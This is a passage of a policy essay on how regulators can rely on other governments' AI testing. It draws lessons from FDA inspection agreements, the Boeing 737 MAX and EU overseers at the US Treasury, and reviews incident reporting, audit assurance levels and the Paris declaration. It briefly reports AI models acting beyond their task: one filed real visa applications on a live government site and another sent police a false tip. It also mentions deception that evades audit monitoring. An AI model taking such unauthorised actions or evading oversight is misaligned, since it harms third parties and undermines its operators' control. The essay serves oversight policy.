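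From 2014, European and American officials assessed each other's drug inspection systems, partly by watching each other's audits, and in March 2017 they revised the agreement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still could not normally share the parts of its inspection reports that contained trade secrets, such as how a company makes a drug. In August 2017 the FDA accepted that EU authorities could protect this information and agreed to send them full reports.

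In November 2017, the FDA began relying on drug factory inspections by eight EU countries whose inspectors it had found capable. It finished assessing the other EU countries in July 2019, more than 20 years after the US and EU signed the original agreement. Both sides kept the right to inspect any factory themselves.

A government that wants to rely on an AI security institute could follow the same order by first watching the institute work, then obtaining full reports, and only then ceasing to repeat the tests. It should also judge each institute separately, as the FDA did, because the British and American institutes differ greatly in funding and staff.

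AI testing is harder than the comparison with medicine inspections suggests. Medicine inspectors on both sides worked to similar written standards, but AI testers have no settled method of that kind. A developer can also change a model within days of a test, while a factory changes slowly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of regulators all relying on the same inspector. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Other countries' authorities then approved it based largely on the FAA's work, as their agreements with the United States encouraged them to do. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

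In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. In October 2019, a review panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

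Foreign authorities had therefore relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. On MCAS, their approvals rested mostly on what Boeing had told the FAA, even though they looked like several separate judgements of the aircraft.

A government that receives a finding from CAISI about Heron, the hypothetical American model, should therefore ask which parts CAISI's own staff produced, and include the answer when it passes the finding on.

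European regulators relied less on the FAA after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. They grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, then examined the design and flew their own test flights. They let it return to service in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Relying on a partner is easier to defend if the regulator can still run its own checks when something goes wrong. A country that closes its testing team because an ally's is better loses that ability.

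### European overseers at the US Treasury

The EU has gone furthest towards placing its own observer with a partner through the Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme, which also led to the Ombudsman's dispute with Europol. The European Commission appoints an overseer who works inside the US Treasury, with US agreement and a US security clearance.

Article 12 of the 2010 agreement on the programme lets independent overseers, including the European one, review every search of the financial data, as it happens or afterwards. If an analyst has not shown why a search is connected to terrorism, the overseers can ask for more information and block the search. They therefore see the partner's ordinary work, not only the results the partner chooses to report.

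An equivalent for AI would be a European official at CAISI who could watch a test of Heron, read the failed runs and ask for ten more attempts. This official could tell the AI Office whether CAISI's summary was fair, perhaps without revealing the secret method. The official would also be a well-informed critic of CAISI's work, which CAISI might not want.

The arrangement has limits even in finance. The overseer checks whether a search is allowed, not whether the resulting intelligence is correct. The Ombudsman's case also shows that having an overseer does not give anyone else access to the files. The two governments should therefore agree at the start on what the observer may report at home, including that the partner refused to answer a question.

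Europe also had bargaining power that few governments have with AI developers. The Americans wanted data stored in Europe, and the European Parliament had rejected an earlier version of the agreement in February 2010. A country with no models and little computing power would have to offer something else, such as skilled testers or knowledge of its own hospitals and power grids.

### What does the partner itself know?

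A regulator can learn from a partner only what reaches that partner, and a great deal may not. American testing is voluntary, so CAISI may know little about a model whose developer has not offered it for testing. The British institute also depends on developers' goodwill, as it found when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

Critics drew different conclusions from that episode. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought any British strategy that depends on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", The Next Web reported. The institute's continued access to OpenAI's models suggests that McBride may be too pessimistic, but a government planning to rely on British tests needs an alternative in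 case they stop.

Washington also has no complete record of what goes wrong during or after testing. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the page failed to load. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. An official who honestly denied such incidents in August would have been wrong, as in the Medicare case.

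The US government began building a reporting system that autumn. On 15 October President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate delays in reporting, but that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

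The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate the cause.

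A foreign regulator should know these definitions before it relies on an American count. The agencies do not count an event as a control incident if an attacker's instructions were its primary cause. A report of "no control incidents" could therefore be true despite many successful jailbreaks that month, or because developers reported nothing.

Hoefer supports incident reporting because collected reports show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. But he points out that a candid report is also useful to anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the developer, which gives developers a reason to word reports guardedly or delay them. The government could reduce this legal risk by protecting developers who report, though that might shield negligent ones.

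The reporting system was still unfinished on 12 November, when Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents and the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical services to report attacks. According to CNA, a law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December. A regulator told by Washington that no incident has occurred should therefore ask which developers report, under what definition and how quickly.

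### Private auditors

A regulator could also rely on private auditors to whom the developer grants access by contract. On 29 September 2026, six American technology companies signed a White House accord that includes such audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the signatories promised internal controls, an internal team, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work.

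Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended these layers of control as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The White House had not announced a decision when officials met the companies on 3 December. There, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

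Those milestones do not include publishing the auditor's report or sending it to another government. A foreign regulator could still ask each company for a copy and should ask how thorough the audit was.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels that would make it easier to judge how far a regulator can rely on a partner's findings. The levels cover the company as well as its models, because a model can do harm inside a company before its release. The paper's cost figures for the levels are rough estimates.

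| Level | Length and access | What the auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts and answers from several versions, plus some internal information | Deliberate concealment; models the company did not mention | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety documents and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
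| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to every model and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described only AAL-1 as immediately achievable, and AAL-3 as perhaps possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. The August trial with Google's Flash Lite gave testers much less access than AAL-2 requires.

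These levels also help a regulator interpret a partner's findings. If CAISI spent three weeks sending prompts to Heron, its work resembles the technical part of an AAL-1 audit, and a finding that Heron showed no dangerous ability does not rule out a hidden one. The paper also recommends that every finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and lapse when those conditions change. A partner could add that list to a confidential conclusion with almost no extra work.

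Supporters of private audits argue that governments may lack the staff and agility to check every developer, and that financial auditors have long handled companies' secrets. The main objection is that a developer may choose and pay its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They want new ways to pay auditors, limits on how much income an auditor gets from one client, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers.

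Their proposal deserves some caution too. The lead author works at AVERI, which took part in the Google trial and promotes this kind of audit, and some co-authors work for companies that insure or certify products. But the published list of what each level can miss is useful even to a reader who distrusts its writers. The accord's milestones include nothing comparable on how deep the audits must go.

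### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris that could make more test results public. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, suggests that the repository could include testing protocols and stress-test results.

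This would help a regulator with no powerful ally, since anyone could compare a partner's private claim with a public result. The signatories also promised stronger early warnings and incident reports. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments promised to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, and that developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. The French president's office presented the declaration as the first to combine companies' commitments in support of a coordinated international response to these risks.

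Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text. But he said such promises would never work without regulators to follow them up, and that voluntary standards had failed before. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

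Britain is also missing from the original list of signatories, although it attended the meeting. Global News counted Japan among the supporters, but the Canadian government's list did not include it. That list was still open to new signatures, so either country may join later.

The word "non-sensitive" may limit the repository more than the missing signatures do. Thurnherr's scheme for the British and American institutes put pre-release test results among the most sensitive items. If signatories classify results the same way, the repository will mostly hold results for models already released. A regulator could still use those to check how accurate a partner's past warnings were. The passage on the repository gives no opening date.

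### A technology stability board

Canada's government wants a permanent "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. On 3 December 2026, days after an attack on Canadian government systems, AI minister Evan Solomon said that countries needed to set something up very quickly. When asked whether the board would definitely exist, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News (2026).

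Supporters can point to bodies that governments created quickly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* cites the International Energy Agency, a response to the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It argues that governments should settle what a new body must do and not wait for a perfect institutional design. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, has called for more international testing and for access to the latest American models.

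The United States is the main obstacle. Mediafax's report on Bailey's remarks, *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*, notes that President Trump has rejected any global oversight of the large American AI companies. A board without American support could share findings on models its members had already tested, but could not get them access to new ones. The Financial Stability Board cannot force its members to act either, and it deals with banks that national authorities can already inspect.

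Even a weak AI board could send experts from several countries to assess each member's testers and publish which testers follow a sound method. Members of the Financial Stability Board similarly review one another's financial rules and publish the results, and the FDA assessed European inspectors. With such an assessment, a regulator in a small country could judge a partner's finding partly by how the board rated the partner's testers, even if it never saw the secret test. Two governments that do not want to wait for a board could start by assessing each other's institutes.
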